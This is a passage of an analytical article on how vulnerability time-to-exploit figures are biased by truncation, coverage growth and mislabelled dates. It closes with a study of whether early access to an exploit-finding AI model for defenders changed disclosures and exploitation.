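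The rest could come from *coverage growth*, a rise in recorded events caused by more or better observers. There is good evidence that the catalogues missed a lot in the early years. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) used data from Proofpoint, Fortinet, AlienVault and GreyNoise, which were already monitoring attacks. Together, these four sources recorded attacks within 12 months of publication on 921 of the 25,159 CVEs published between June 2016 and June 2018, or about 460 CVEs a year. Zero Day Clock has only 273 flaws for its whole 2018 cohort, despite more than seven years of follow-up, and at least half of those have delays of 771 days or more. The four sources may have defined exploitation more loosely, but they evidently recorded many quick attacks that never reached the catalogues.

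*Software Updates Strategies* (2022) provides another early benchmark. It covers campaigns by advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced and often state-linked groups that carry out long intrusions. Roughly 40% of the flaws in its database were first attacked before their CVE was published, and roughly 27% were first attacked within a month afterward. These groups can afford more zero-days than most attackers, so 40% is probably too high for flaws in general, but it is about twice the 19% that Zero Day Clock reports for 2018.

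Counts of early attacks also depend on how the people collecting the data label it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy first counted 458 flaws exploited before disclosure. They then discovered that one of their collectors had recorded the publication of exploit code as exploitation. Correcting this reduced the count to 86.

We cannot tell whether attackers got faster or detection got better by dividing by all CVEs. A fairer comparison would keep the means of detection constant, for instance by counting only attacks detected by sensors that were running in both 2018 and 2025.

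### Fixed follow-up windows

The simplest remedy for right truncation is to give every flaw the same amount of time. For a window of *w* days, the measure for year *y* is

$$p_w(y) = \frac{\text{CVEs published in year } y \text{ and exploited within } w \text{ days}}{\text{all CVEs published in year } y},$$

leaving out any flaw disclosed less than *w* days before the data was collected. Jacobs and colleagues did this with a window of 12 months, the only one that all of their sources had in common, and got 3.7%. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, uses windows of one month and three months.

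In the constant-delay example, attackers exploit 51% of the flaws within a year in every cohort, so the line on the chart would be flat. But a fixed window leaves out recent flaws and any attacks that happen after the window ends. In December 2026, a one-year window can include only flaws disclosed by December 2025.

A fixed window doesn't remove the effect of coverage growth, because better observers will find more attacks within any window. It can help to measure the share of flaws exploited within a year that were exploited within 30 days, or *p*₃₀/*p*₃₆₅. In the example, this ratio is 62% in every cohort. If observers in 2018 missed half of all attacks, quick and slow alike, *p*₃₀ and *p*₃₆₅ would both halve and the ratio would still be 62%.

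But coverage doesn't always grow evenly. When VulnCheck issues CVEs for flaws that are already under attack, it adds only quick cases, so the ratio rises even if attackers haven't changed their behavior.

### Counting the flaws that nobody has exploited

Fixed windows discard some information. An analyst with a list of all CVEs, including those with no known attack, can instead use *survival analysis*, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live.

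If a CVE was published 200 days ago and has no known attack, its delay is *right-censored*, meaning we know only that it is longer than 200 days. In right truncation, such cases are missing from the data altogether. According to *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024), leaving out censored cases has the same effect as truncating the data and makes delays look too short. Any median calculated only from exploited flaws leaves these cases out.

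The standard way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier estimator,

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{k:\,t_k \le t} \frac{n_k - d_k}{n_k}.$$

Here *S*(*t*) is the probability that a flaw is still unexploited *t* days after disclosure. At each delay *t*ₖ with at least one first attack, *d*ₖ is the number of flaws first exploited, and *n*ₖ is the number still unexploited and under observation just before then. A recent flaw that is still unexploited counts towards *n*ₖ only for as long as analysts have watched it, so they don't have to guess when its first attack will come.

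Cyentia, a security research firm, shows the calculation for 1,000 vulnerabilities on companies' systems, where the event is a repair and 250 vulnerabilities were still open when the data ended. Companies fixed 10 of the 1,000 on day 0, so the curve starts at 0.99. They fixed 27 of the remaining 990 the next day, so it falls to 0.99 × (1 − 27/990) = 0.963. Repeating this step for each day leaves about 36% still open after three months. For the 750 fixed vulnerabilities alone, the median time to repair is 20 days and the mean is 70. Cyentia distrusts such averages because they change with the length of data collection.

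Several studies have applied the estimator to CVEs. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) uses it for the time from the introduction of a flaw into the Linux kernel to its repair. Householder and colleagues used it for the publication of exploit code, and their result depends heavily on which flaws are counted. *The Secret Life of CVEs* summarises their finding as 75% of CVEs having an available exploit within 28 days. But Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report that only 3,164 of the 75,807 CVEs in the Householder study had public exploit code at all. The 75% can therefore apply only to those 3,164, which means that about 3% of all the CVEs had an available exploit within 28 days.

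Most flaws will probably never see an attack. *Mixture cure models* allow for this, and take their name from cancer patients who recover and never relapse. *Identification of Risk Factors for Relapse in Childhood Leukemia* gives the formula as

$$S(t) = (1-\pi) + \pi\,S_u(t).$$

For software, π is the fraction of flaws that attackers will eventually exploit, and *S*ᵤ(*t*) is the survival curve for those flaws alone. If π were 3.7%, the curve for all CVEs would flatten at 96.3% and never fall to 50%, so CVEs as a whole would have no median time to exploit. Any published median describes only the minority of CVEs that are exploited.

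The height of the flat part gives an estimate of the never-exploited fraction, but only if follow-up is long enough, according to *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*. Suppose π is 3.7% and the exploited flaws follow the constant-delay pattern. After a year, attackers have exploited 1.9% of all CVEs. An analyst who took 1.9% as the final total would conclude that 58% of eventual attacks come on day 0. This is the same mistake as before, and it is hard to rule out for real flaws because nothing in the data distinguishes a flaw that attackers will never use from one they haven't used yet.

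### Reverse-time methods from AIDS research

Sometimes an analyst has only a list of exploited flaws. Researchers faced the same problem in the 1980s when they studied how long HIV infection takes to develop into AIDS. They knew the date of infection for patients infected through a blood transfusion, but they found those patients only after an AIDS diagnosis. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* recounts how Lagakos and colleagues dealt with this by treating the process in reverse time.

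The method uses older cohorts to work out what is still missing from newer ones. Two cohorts from the constant-delay example each have 1,000 flaws that attackers will eventually exploit.

| Cohort | Exploited on day 0 | Later in year 1 | In year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, followed for two years | 300 | 214 | 149 |
| Newer, followed for one year | 300 | 214 | not yet seen |

Pooling the two lists gives a day-0 share of 600 out of 1,177, or 51%. The reverse-time method starts from the longest delays. Only the older cohort could include attacks in year 2, and 514 of its 663 listed flaws (77.5%) were first attacked within one year. Both cohorts cover year 1, when 600 of 1,028 first attacks (58.4%) came on day 0. Multiplying the two percentages gives 45%, the correct day-0 share among flaws exploited within two years.

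Seaman and colleagues give the general formula as

$$\hat F(t) = \prod_{j=t+1}^{\tau}\left(1 - \frac{D_j}{M_j}\right),$$

where τ is the longest follow-up in the data and *D*ⱼ is the number of cases with a delay of exactly *j*. *M*ⱼ is the number with a delay of *j* or less, among cases old enough for a delay of *j* to have been visible.

The answer of 45% is still well above the true long-run share of 30%. The method can't say how many flaws attackers will first exploit after more than two years, because no such flaw could be in the data. To go further, the analyst has to assume a mathematical shape for the delays. Each observed delay *x*ᵢ then enters the calculation relative to the chance of seeing it at all:

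$$L(\theta) = \prod_i \frac{f(x_i;\theta)}{F(c_i;\theta)}.$$

Here *f* is the assumed density of delays, *F* is the probability of a delay up to a given length, *c*ᵢ is the follow-up time for case *i*, and θ stands for the parameters to be estimated. A naive analysis leaves out the denominator. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* compares naive and corrected estimates for drug side effects. Those databases resemble lists of exploited flaws because a patient appears in them only after a reaction.

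The correction can be large and very uncertain. Seaman and colleagues applied it to 304 people in England who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020, on average 7.1 days after their symptoms began. With one family of curves, the corrected estimates of that average ranged from 19 to 36 days, depending on whether the researchers estimated the epidemic's growth rate from the sample or took it from an earlier study. A corrected median for the newest cohort of exploited flaws would probably have a similarly wide range.

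### Delays traced back from attacks

VulnCheck's reports group flaws by the year of the first known attack and measure the delay back to each flaw's publication. This avoids right truncation but creates a different bias when the number of flaws is growing.

Suppose attackers exploit a third of each year's cohort of new flaws in the first year, another third in the second and the rest in the third. Three successive cohorts contain 300, 600 and 1,200 flaws. In the third year, attackers exploit 100 flaws from the oldest cohort, 200 from the middle one and 400 from the newest. So 57% of that year's newly exploited flaws are less than a year old, even though the delays are the same for every cohort. Short delays are overrepresented because each cohort is larger than the one before.

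Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, describe the same effect in contact tracing, where researchers start from a patient and look back to the person who infected them. If cases grow exponentially at rate *r*, the delays seen by looking back have the density

$$f_B(t) = \frac{e^{-rt} f(t)}{\int_0^\infty e^{-rs} f(s)\,ds},$$

where *f* is the true density. For an exponential delay with a mean of 1,000 days, the mean seen by looking back is 1/(*r* + 0.001) days, with *r* measured per day. It is 667 days if the number of flaws grows by 20% a year and 345 days if it doubles every year. Adding back the 30% of flaws hit on day 0, the observed median is 337 days with no growth, 131 days with 20% growth and zero with yearly doubling.

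Steady growth makes every year's figure too short by the same amount, so growth must speed up to create a downward trend. The relevant growth is in flaws that attackers will eventually exploit, and it may be much slower than the growth in CVEs. Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the first event and correcting for truncation, which they consider more reliable than looking back and correcting for growth. They advise against correcting for both at once, because this overestimates the delay.

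Faster growth in published CVEs could explain part of the fall in VulnCheck's median in the first half of 2026. But it would also have raised the share of flaws exploited by publication day, and that share fell.

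## Timelines rebuilt from dated records

To check a time-to-exploit figure, an analyst has to know which record supplied each date. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, recorded this for every flaw that one copy of Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source database, listed with evidence of exploitation. In their results, published in November 2026, about two-thirds of the exploitation dates were the day someone added the flaw to a catalogue.

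### How Bonhomme and Dulaunoy chose the dates

The database combines CVE records, security advisories, KEV catalogues and "sightings", which are individual reports of an attack or of exploit code. One flaw can therefore have several possible dates for the same event, and the rule is to take the earliest. Suppose a honeypot detects an attack on 3 March, CISA lists the flaw on 10 March, and a researcher reports another attack on 20 March. The rule gives 3 March as the start of exploitation, but this is only an upper bound because earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

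The rule's weakness is that one wrong early date displaces any number of correct later ones. For example, software makers sometimes add new flaws to old advisories. One flaw from 2026 got its disclosure date from a 2024 advisory, which made the wait for a patch look like 744 days instead of 21. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy now look for wording that shows when a flaw was added to an advisory, and use the date of that revision.

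Many sources give a day but no time. If an attack and a patch are both dated 5 June, either could have come first by up to a day, so the researchers record the order as unknown instead of calling the delay zero. They treat a timestamp of exactly midnight the same way, because many data feeds use midnight to mean "some time that day".

### What the records contain

On 3 November 2026 the database had exploitation evidence for 3,758 flaws.

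| Event | Flaws with a date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 3,756 | 99.9% |
| Disclosure | 3,688 | 98.1% |
| Publication of exploit code | 1,367 | 36.4% |
| Patch | 590 | 15.7% |
| Discovery | 362 | 9.6% |
| Report to the software's maker | 0 | 0% |

Of the 3,758 flaws, 590 (15.7%) have a patch date, and Red Hat and Microsoft supplied 532 of those dates. Most other software makers don't publish dated fixes in a form that a program can read, so a flaw without a patch date may still have a patch. Among the 3,168 flaws with no patch date, 821 have a link labelled "patch" but nothing to show when the patch came out.

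The discovery dates are even less useful. All but one come from Red Hat, which distributes other developers' software, and mark the day Red Hat learned of the flaw. More than half are later than the public disclosure.

The exploitation dates look almost complete, but they record several different things.

| What the exploitation date records | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Listing in a KEV catalogue | 2,401 |
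| First-hand observation by a honeypot or similar sensor | 875 |
| Post on the messaging service Telegram | 343 |
| Sighting that repeats a catalogue listing | 87 |
| Other sighting | 50 |

Nearly all the first-hand observations come from Shadowserver. A language model sorted the Telegram posts, and nobody has measured how accurately it did so.

The 1,041 backlog dates fall on bulk-listing days, when a single catalogue listed at least 25 flaws or the database imported at least 25 entries from one catalogue. On 14 October 2023, for instance, the import of Shadowserver's history added 324 flaws. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded such dates when they calculated intervals to or from exploitation.

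### The intervals

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report positive and negative intervals separately because averaging them together would mix attacks on secret flaws with attacks on public ones.

| Interval | Which came first | Flaws | Median (days) | Middle half (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to exploitation | Disclosure | 2,389 | 298 | 27.6 to 1,316.8 |
| Disclosure to exploitation | Exploitation | 69 | −4.3 | −24.4 to −1.5 |
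| Exploitation to patch | Exploitation | 59 | 7.6 | 3.8 to 22.4 |
| Exploitation to patch | Patch | 307 | −188.3 | −1,544.4 to −28.4 |
| Disclosure to patch | Disclosure | 365 | 13.3 | 5.1 to 42.2 |

The third row covers the 59 flaws that attackers seem to have exploited before a patch was available. However, the exploitation date for 50 of them is the date a catalogue listed the flaw, and the patch date for 42 is the date Red Hat released a fix. The 7.6 days are therefore mostly the time between a catalogue listing and one distributor's fix.

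The true exposure could be longer, because attacks may have begun before the listing, or shorter, because the original developer may have released a fix before Red Hat did. For the five flaws with a first-hand observation of an attack, the median wait was 22.7 days, about three times as long, but five cases are too few to conclude much.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy warn against concluding from the fourth row that the patch came half a year before the first attack. In most of these cases, a catalogue listed the flaw long after the software's maker had fixed it.

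### How the figures date the catalogues

Late listings also lengthen the 298-day figure, just as they lengthen the delays in Zero Day Clock's oldest cohorts. Excluding bulk-listing days removes only the most obvious examples, because old flaws added ten at a time fall below the threshold of 25. A quarter of the positive delays exceed 1,316 days, and we can't tell how many of those flaws really went unexploited for that long.

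In his check of the European Union's vulnerability database, Mayoral-Vilches measured the time from each flaw's publication to its listing as exploited. The median fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 24 for 2022 and five for 2023. Of his 1,632 records, 1,628 also appear in CISA's catalogue, which opened in November 2021. He sets aside the years before it opened but keeps 2021. If the exploited flaws published in 2021 were spread evenly over the year, half of them became public at least 124 days before the catalogue opened. The opening date could therefore account for a large part of the 202 days, so the smaller fall from 24 days to five is the better evidence.

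### Why 298 days and zero can both be correct

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's figure of 298 days and Zero Day Clock's median of zero for 2025 describe different sets of flaws, so the first does not refute the second. The median of zero is for a single year, while the 298-day figure covers flaws of all ages and excludes any that were exploited before disclosure or on the same day.

Putting those cases back would lower the median, but not to zero. Excluding bulk-listing days, there are 2,715 exploitation dates. Disclosure came first for 2,389 flaws, exploitation came first for 69, and the other 257 have no disclosure date or no clear order. Even if all 257 had a delay of zero, only 12% of the delays would be zero or negative, and the median would still be more than 27 days.

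The mix of years probably matters more. Mayoral-Vilches used listing dates, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy mostly did, yet his medians are in single digits from 2023 onwards because he grouped flaws by year of publication. (Right truncation also shortens the delays for his newest groups.)

The choice of software can make just as large a difference within one period. Mosk followed flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. The median time to the first evidence of exploitation was zero days for one group of technology firms and 175 days for Chinese firms. A single median for all vulnerabilities does not show differences of this size.

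### When exploit code counts as an attack

Mislabelled entries from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code, inflated Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first count of flaws exploited before disclosure. Their database had no label for exploit code at the time, so a collecting program stored each entry as a sighting of exploitation. This affected 2,225 of the 5,620 exploitation dates (40%) in the first measurement, made on 28 October 2026.

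After the researchers corrected the labels, the number of flaws with evidence of exploitation fell to 3,574. Among flaws patched after exploitation apparently began, the median wait for a patch fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. The formulas did not change. They found the mistake only because they could trace each date to its source, which is not possible with most published averages.

They made other corrections in the following days. The Linux distributor SUSE republishes Red Hat's advisories under Red Hat's own identifiers, and the database had kept about 3,600 of SUSE's copies in place of the originals. Restoring the originals moved 49 patch dates earlier. The run of 28 October had found 79 flaws with evidence of exploitation before a patch. After the corrections, 55 of them remained, and another week of data raised the total to 59.

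Researchers had known for years that exploit code was being confused with attacks. Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, pointed out that the "exploit" dates in a popular vulnerability database recorded when working code became known. Security researchers often write such code to show a software maker that a flaw deserves a reward, so the code tends to appear by the day of disclosure. That makes the flaw look like a zero-day even if no criminal ever exploits it.

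Allodi and Massacci also compared Exploit-DB with the flaws that the antivirus company Symantec had seen in real attacks. Of the 8,122 flaws with code in Exploit-DB, only 393 (under 5%) were among the 1,277 on Symantec's list, and 69% of the flaws on Symantec's list had no entry in Exploit-DB. Symantec could see only what its own products detected, so the real overlap may be larger. Still, published exploit code was a poor guide to which flaws attackers used, and there is little reason to expect its publication date to be a good guide to when they used them.

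### Attacks that began long before disclosure

*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes one of the best early measurements, a search through data from 11 million computers running Symantec's software. It relied on neither catalogues nor exploit code. Dumitras told eWeek that earlier researchers had estimated the length of zero-day attacks from the creation dates of public exploit code, and that he and Bilge wanted to look at exploits used in actual attacks.

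Their method worked backwards from known flaws:

1. Take a disclosed flaw in Windows or in a Windows program, and find the names of the viruses or worms that exploit it.
2. Search the antivirus records for files that Symantec had detected under those names.
3. Look up each file in a separate history of everything that participating users had downloaded since February 2008, including files that nobody had recognised as malicious at the time.
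4. If any of the files appeared before the flaw's disclosure, count the flaw as a zero-day.

The search found 18 zero-days. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and averaged 312 days. Bilge and Dumitras call these durations lower bounds because the download history does not cover the period before February 2008.

Eleven of the 18 flaws had no previous record of use in zero-day attacks. The search could not detect attacks that used web pages or other non-executable files, and it missed most of the 43 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same four years. Because public reports and the search were each far from complete, a rise in recorded zero-days since then could partly reflect better detection.

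The average of 312 days also helps to explain Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's median of only 4.3 days for exploitation before disclosure. The discovery of an attack often leads to the disclosure of the flaw behind it, so the first public evidence tends to appear shortly before disclosure even if the attack has been going on for months. Bilge and Dumitras could look further back because they had the old files. (One figure is a median and the other a mean, and the samples differ, so the ratio between them has no precise meaning.)

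The earlier figure, that attackers first exploited roughly 40% of flaws before the flaws were published, comes from *Software Updates Strategies*. The researchers read more than 500 reports and blog posts on campaigns by 86 advanced persistent threat groups between 2008 and 2020, and recorded when each campaign first used a given flaw. They found 118 flaws. For roughly 10% of these, the first exploitation came more than a year after publication.

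These dates are accurate only to the month, because most of the reports gave no day. A flaw published on 29 January and exploited on 1 February counts as a month old, although only three days had passed. The early years also have fewer reports, so the apparent growth in zero-day use may come from better documentation.

The 40% is a share of flaws, not campaigns. Of the 162 campaigns that exploited any flaw, 119 used only flaws that were already public. A zero-day can also remain useful to attackers for years after disclosure, as other groups adopt it.

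### Whether fast exploitation is new

In 2004, security companies were already reporting a collapse in the time to exploit. *Symantec Internet Security Threat Report*, a Symantec announcement carried by Scoop, put the average time from a flaw's disclosure to the *release of an exploit* at 5.8 days for the first half of that year. *HACKERS COSTING ENTERPRISES BILLIONS* (RandallM, 2004), a post to a security mailing list, quotes press coverage that described the same finding as the time to the "first exploit by hackers", which had "collapsed from several weeks" to less than six days. The press had treated the release of exploit code as an attack, a similar error to the one in the mislabelled data 22 years later.

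Symantec's average then stayed almost level, at 6.4 days in the second half of 2004 and 6.0 in the first half of 2005. According to Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2005), the measure covered only flaws that needed fairly complex exploit code, and excluded code published by the flaw's discoverer. That exclusion probably raised the average, since discoverers often publish their code together with the flaw. Short follow-up lowered the average, because the report on January to June 2005 came out in September and couldn't include an exploit that took a year to appear.

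Later studies of exploit code also found short delays. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined six years of CVEs. For those with public exploit code, the median time to its publication was two days, but the mean was 91 days because a minority took much longer. A writer could therefore make exploits seem quick or slow to arrive by choosing which figure to quote.

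On the code-sharing site GitHub, the median gap between a CVE's publication and its first exploit was six days in both 2023 and 2024 and one day in 2025, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). The drop in 2025 could be a real acceleration, but Householder and colleagues found a median of just two days for the years before 2020.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's median for the same interval is 610 days. Their sample contains only flaws with evidence of exploitation, and the figure excludes code that appeared before disclosure. The median also depends on when code reached Exploit-DB or a Telegram channel. If someone had posted an exploit elsewhere years earlier, the database would not include that earlier date.

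The closest thing to a common measure for real attacks is the share of flaws first exploited within about a month of disclosure, counting only those first exploited after disclosure.

| Source | Flaws covered | First exploited within about a month |
|---|---|---|
| Bilge and Dumitras | Disclosed 2008–2011 | 42% |
| *Software Updates Strategies* | Used in campaigns 2008–2020 | 47% |
| Mandiant, counted from the patch | 2018–2019 sample | 64% |
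| Mandiant, counted from the patch | Disclosed in 2023 | 56% |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | All years, without bulk-listing days | About 25% |

The last value follows from the lower quartile of 27.6 days and is probably so low because of late listings. The other values cover different kinds of attackers and different lengths of follow-up, so neither the rise from 42% to 64% nor the fall from 64% to 56% is good evidence of a trend. But these values show that quick attacks on newly public flaws were common well before AI could have helped.

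Symantec's figure of six days for 2004 adds to the doubts about Zero Day Clock's figure of 771 days for 2018. If both measured the same thing, attackers would have become more than a hundred times slower between those years.

None of these studies rules out that quick exploitation has become more common. Repeating Bilge and Dumitras's search on current antivirus data would be a fairer test, because it would date attacks in both periods from files on real computers. Both periods would need download histories of the same length, since a longer history would reveal earlier attacks even if nothing had changed.

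## A natural experiment on defenders with stronger AI

Defenders can also shorten the time attackers have to use a flaw by finding and fixing it first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, compared these companies with others that had no access. Those with access disclosed more than twice as many flaws as he would otherwise have expected, but the number that attackers exploited did not measurably change.

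### The firms and the comparison groups

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. According to its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), twelve partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Anthropic itself, would use the model for defensive security work. IBM joined in May, and Mosk treats these 13 as the firms with access.

They had a large advantage. On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to build working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 40.7 and 38.1, and GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models, scored 21.4.

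Mosk uses a *difference-in-differences* design, which measures how much more disclosures changed at the firms with access than at a comparison group. Comparing only the firms with access before and after would be misleading because other firms' disclosures were also rising in 2026. The design assumes that disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

Mosk's main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and several makers of home routers. Anthropic's terms barred them from using any of its models throughout the study. The second group is 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. About 150 more organisations received access in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Some of the 26 may have been among them, so Mosk ends the second comparison in May.

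The average Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month in the six months before the launch and 116 in the six months after, or 3.96 times as many. The Chinese firms' combined total rose from 157 a month to 193, or 1.23 times as many. The design compares these two increases, and dividing 3.96 by 1.23 gives a 3.2-fold rise relative to the Chinese firms.

Mosk's headline estimate is lower because his main regression gives every firm equal weight:

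$$\log(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,G_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here *N*ᵢₜ is the number of flaws published in month *t* in firm *i*'s products. αᵢ accounts for the firm's usual level, and δₜ for anything that affected all firms that month. *G*ᵢₜ is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has access and 0 otherwise, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of β is 0.784, which means about 2.2 times as many disclosures (e^0.784). Disclosures for Google and Microsoft grew far more than that, while those for the Linux Foundation hardly changed.

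When Mosk repeated the analysis with a pretend launch one year earlier, he found no effect.

### More disclosures without slower fixes

Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and the number that each firm's own staff found went from about 4 a month to 32, so the additional flaws were not mostly minor. The firms also don't seem to have been releasing a backlog of old flaws, which would have lengthened the median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record. That time fell from 75 days to 22.

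Mosk measured repair times using records from the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software makers and publishes an advisory once a fix is out. Glasswing firms did not become slower than other firms at fixing these flaws, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The developers who package Linux for users also passed on fixes as quickly as before, with a median of one day.

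These measures cover only flaws that firms had disclosed and fixed, and many others had not reached that stage. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, whereas Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had a patch. Most were still within the usual 90-day period for a fix, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The Next Web, covering VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026, wrote that more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline.

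### A lower share but a similar number

Mosk gives every flaw the same follow-up, either one month or three, and his data ended on 28 October 2026.

| Share of Glasswing firms' flaws | Change relative to Chinese firms | Change relative to large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | −0.92 points, from 1.42% | −0.61 points, from 1.64% (not significant) |
| Exploited within three months | −0.78 points, from 1.73% (not significant) | −1.24 points, from 1.89% |
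| Exploited by publication day (zero-days) | −0.85 points, from 1.20% | −0.87 points, from 1.42% |

The starting rates differ because the two comparisons cover different periods. Only the fall in zero-days is statistically significant in both comparisons. It is about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and 60% relative to the others. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established" because the treated group has only 13 firms.

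However, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. A hypothetical group of firms shows how the share of flaws that are exploited can fall even when the number stays the same.

| Situation | Flaws disclosed | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |
| After: attackers ignore all the added flaws | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |
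| After: defenders fix two flaws that attackers would have used | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| After: attackers also use three of the added flaws | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |

The share falls in all three "after" rows, but the number of flaws used against victims stays the same in one, falls in another and rises in the last. The share helps a security team decide whether a new flaw needs urgent attention, but the count is a better measure of harm. It is still incomplete, because attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

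Mosk's results look most like the row in which attackers ignore the added flaws. If disclosures grow 2.2-fold and the number exploited stays the same, the share exploited falls by 55%. The measured one-month fall relative to the Chinese firms was 65%, which is close given the uncertainty.

The fall in the zero-day share has a similar explanation. Defenders often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, but the flaws they find by scanning code usually have no known attack. Adding many scanned flaws therefore lowers the zero-day share even if the number of zero-days stays the same. If defenders had been finding flaws just before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should have fallen too. But the Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in six months. Mosk also notes that attackers had largely developed that period's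 zero-days before the launch.

The "did not change" result is consistent with a wide range of effects. The standard errors in the comparison with the large non-Chinese firms give a 95% interval from a 68% fall to a 38% rise in the number of flaws exploited within three months. For flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure, the interval is from a 78% fall to almost a tripling. The study therefore can't rule out that the additional disclosures helped attackers considerably.

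The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly matching the rise in disclosures in that comparison, so attackers had more to use. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the best expected return. If so, the number of attacks could rise once AI reduces the effort each one takes.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

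Anthropic did not choose the firms at random. They are among the world's largest software makers and might have increased their use of AI anyway. The estimated effect of Mythos Preview on disclosures falls from about 120% to 63% when Mosk allows for a separate change in February 2026, the month Anthropic released its public model Claude Opus 4.6. Partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so the two effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, adds that greater interest in looking for bugs may explain part of the rise.

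The large non-Chinese firms are more similar to the Glasswing firms, and the estimated rise in disclosures is only about 40% when they are the comparison group. That estimate covers just the first two months after the launch, before the largest increases. Some of these 26 firms may also have had the model already, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. According to Anthropic's May update, Cloudflare, one of the 26, had found 2,000 bugs through Glasswing.

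Chinese firms also disclose flaws under different rules. Since 2021 they have had to report them to a government ministry within two days, and they may not share details with most foreign organisations. This does not bias the design if the rules stayed constant, but a tightening in April 2026 would. Mosk looked for signs of a tightening and found that Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, while the share published through independent organisations barely changed, from 63% to 61%. This check would miss flaws that Chinese authorities kept out of every public database.

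Differences in detection are a bigger problem for the exploitation results. For flaws published before the launch, attackers eventually exploited 1.6% of those in Chinese products and 2.4% of those in Glasswing products. But the first evidence of exploitation came within 90 days for only 38% of the exploited flaws in Chinese products, compared with 76% in Glasswing products. The three-month comparison therefore includes only eight exploited Chinese flaws, and a few more or fewer would change the estimate noticeably. Some Glasswing firms also run teams that look for attacks. If those teams had less time for this after April, recorded exploitation would have fallen even if attacks had not.

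*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) gives an example of how much the count of exploited flaws depends on who is watching for attacks. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical-records program, and recorded attacks on five new flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE identifiers. CISA's catalogue listed none of OpenEMR's flaws, so a study that used only that catalogue would have counted all five as unexploited.

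Finally, Mosk has no data on whether users installed the fixes, which many organisations are slow to do.

### The wider surge in 2026

Disclosures were rising far beyond the Glasswing firms. By mid-November 2026, public records listed more than 100,000 new flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*). VulnCheck told the press that researchers had found most of the new flaws with AI's help. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) had cited a forecast of roughly 66,000.

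AI is not the only cause. Zero Day Clock points out that the CVE programme now lets more organisations issue identifiers, which increases the number of records even if nobody finds more flaws. The project therefore does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of CVEs.

VulnCheck does make that division, and finds that the exploited share is steady at about 1.4%. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 1,363 exploited flaws out of 100,222 by 13 November. If the share was also 1.4% in 2025, when there were 48,150 CVEs, the number exploited has roughly doubled from about 670. At the Glasswing firms, by contrast, the share fell and the count stayed about the same.

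The size of the rise depends on which flaws count toward the earlier year's total. Garrity's total of 884 for 2025 includes older flaws and equals 1.8% of that year's CVEs. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports 422, counting only flaws published in 2025. A steady share is good evidence only if the same definition applies to both years.

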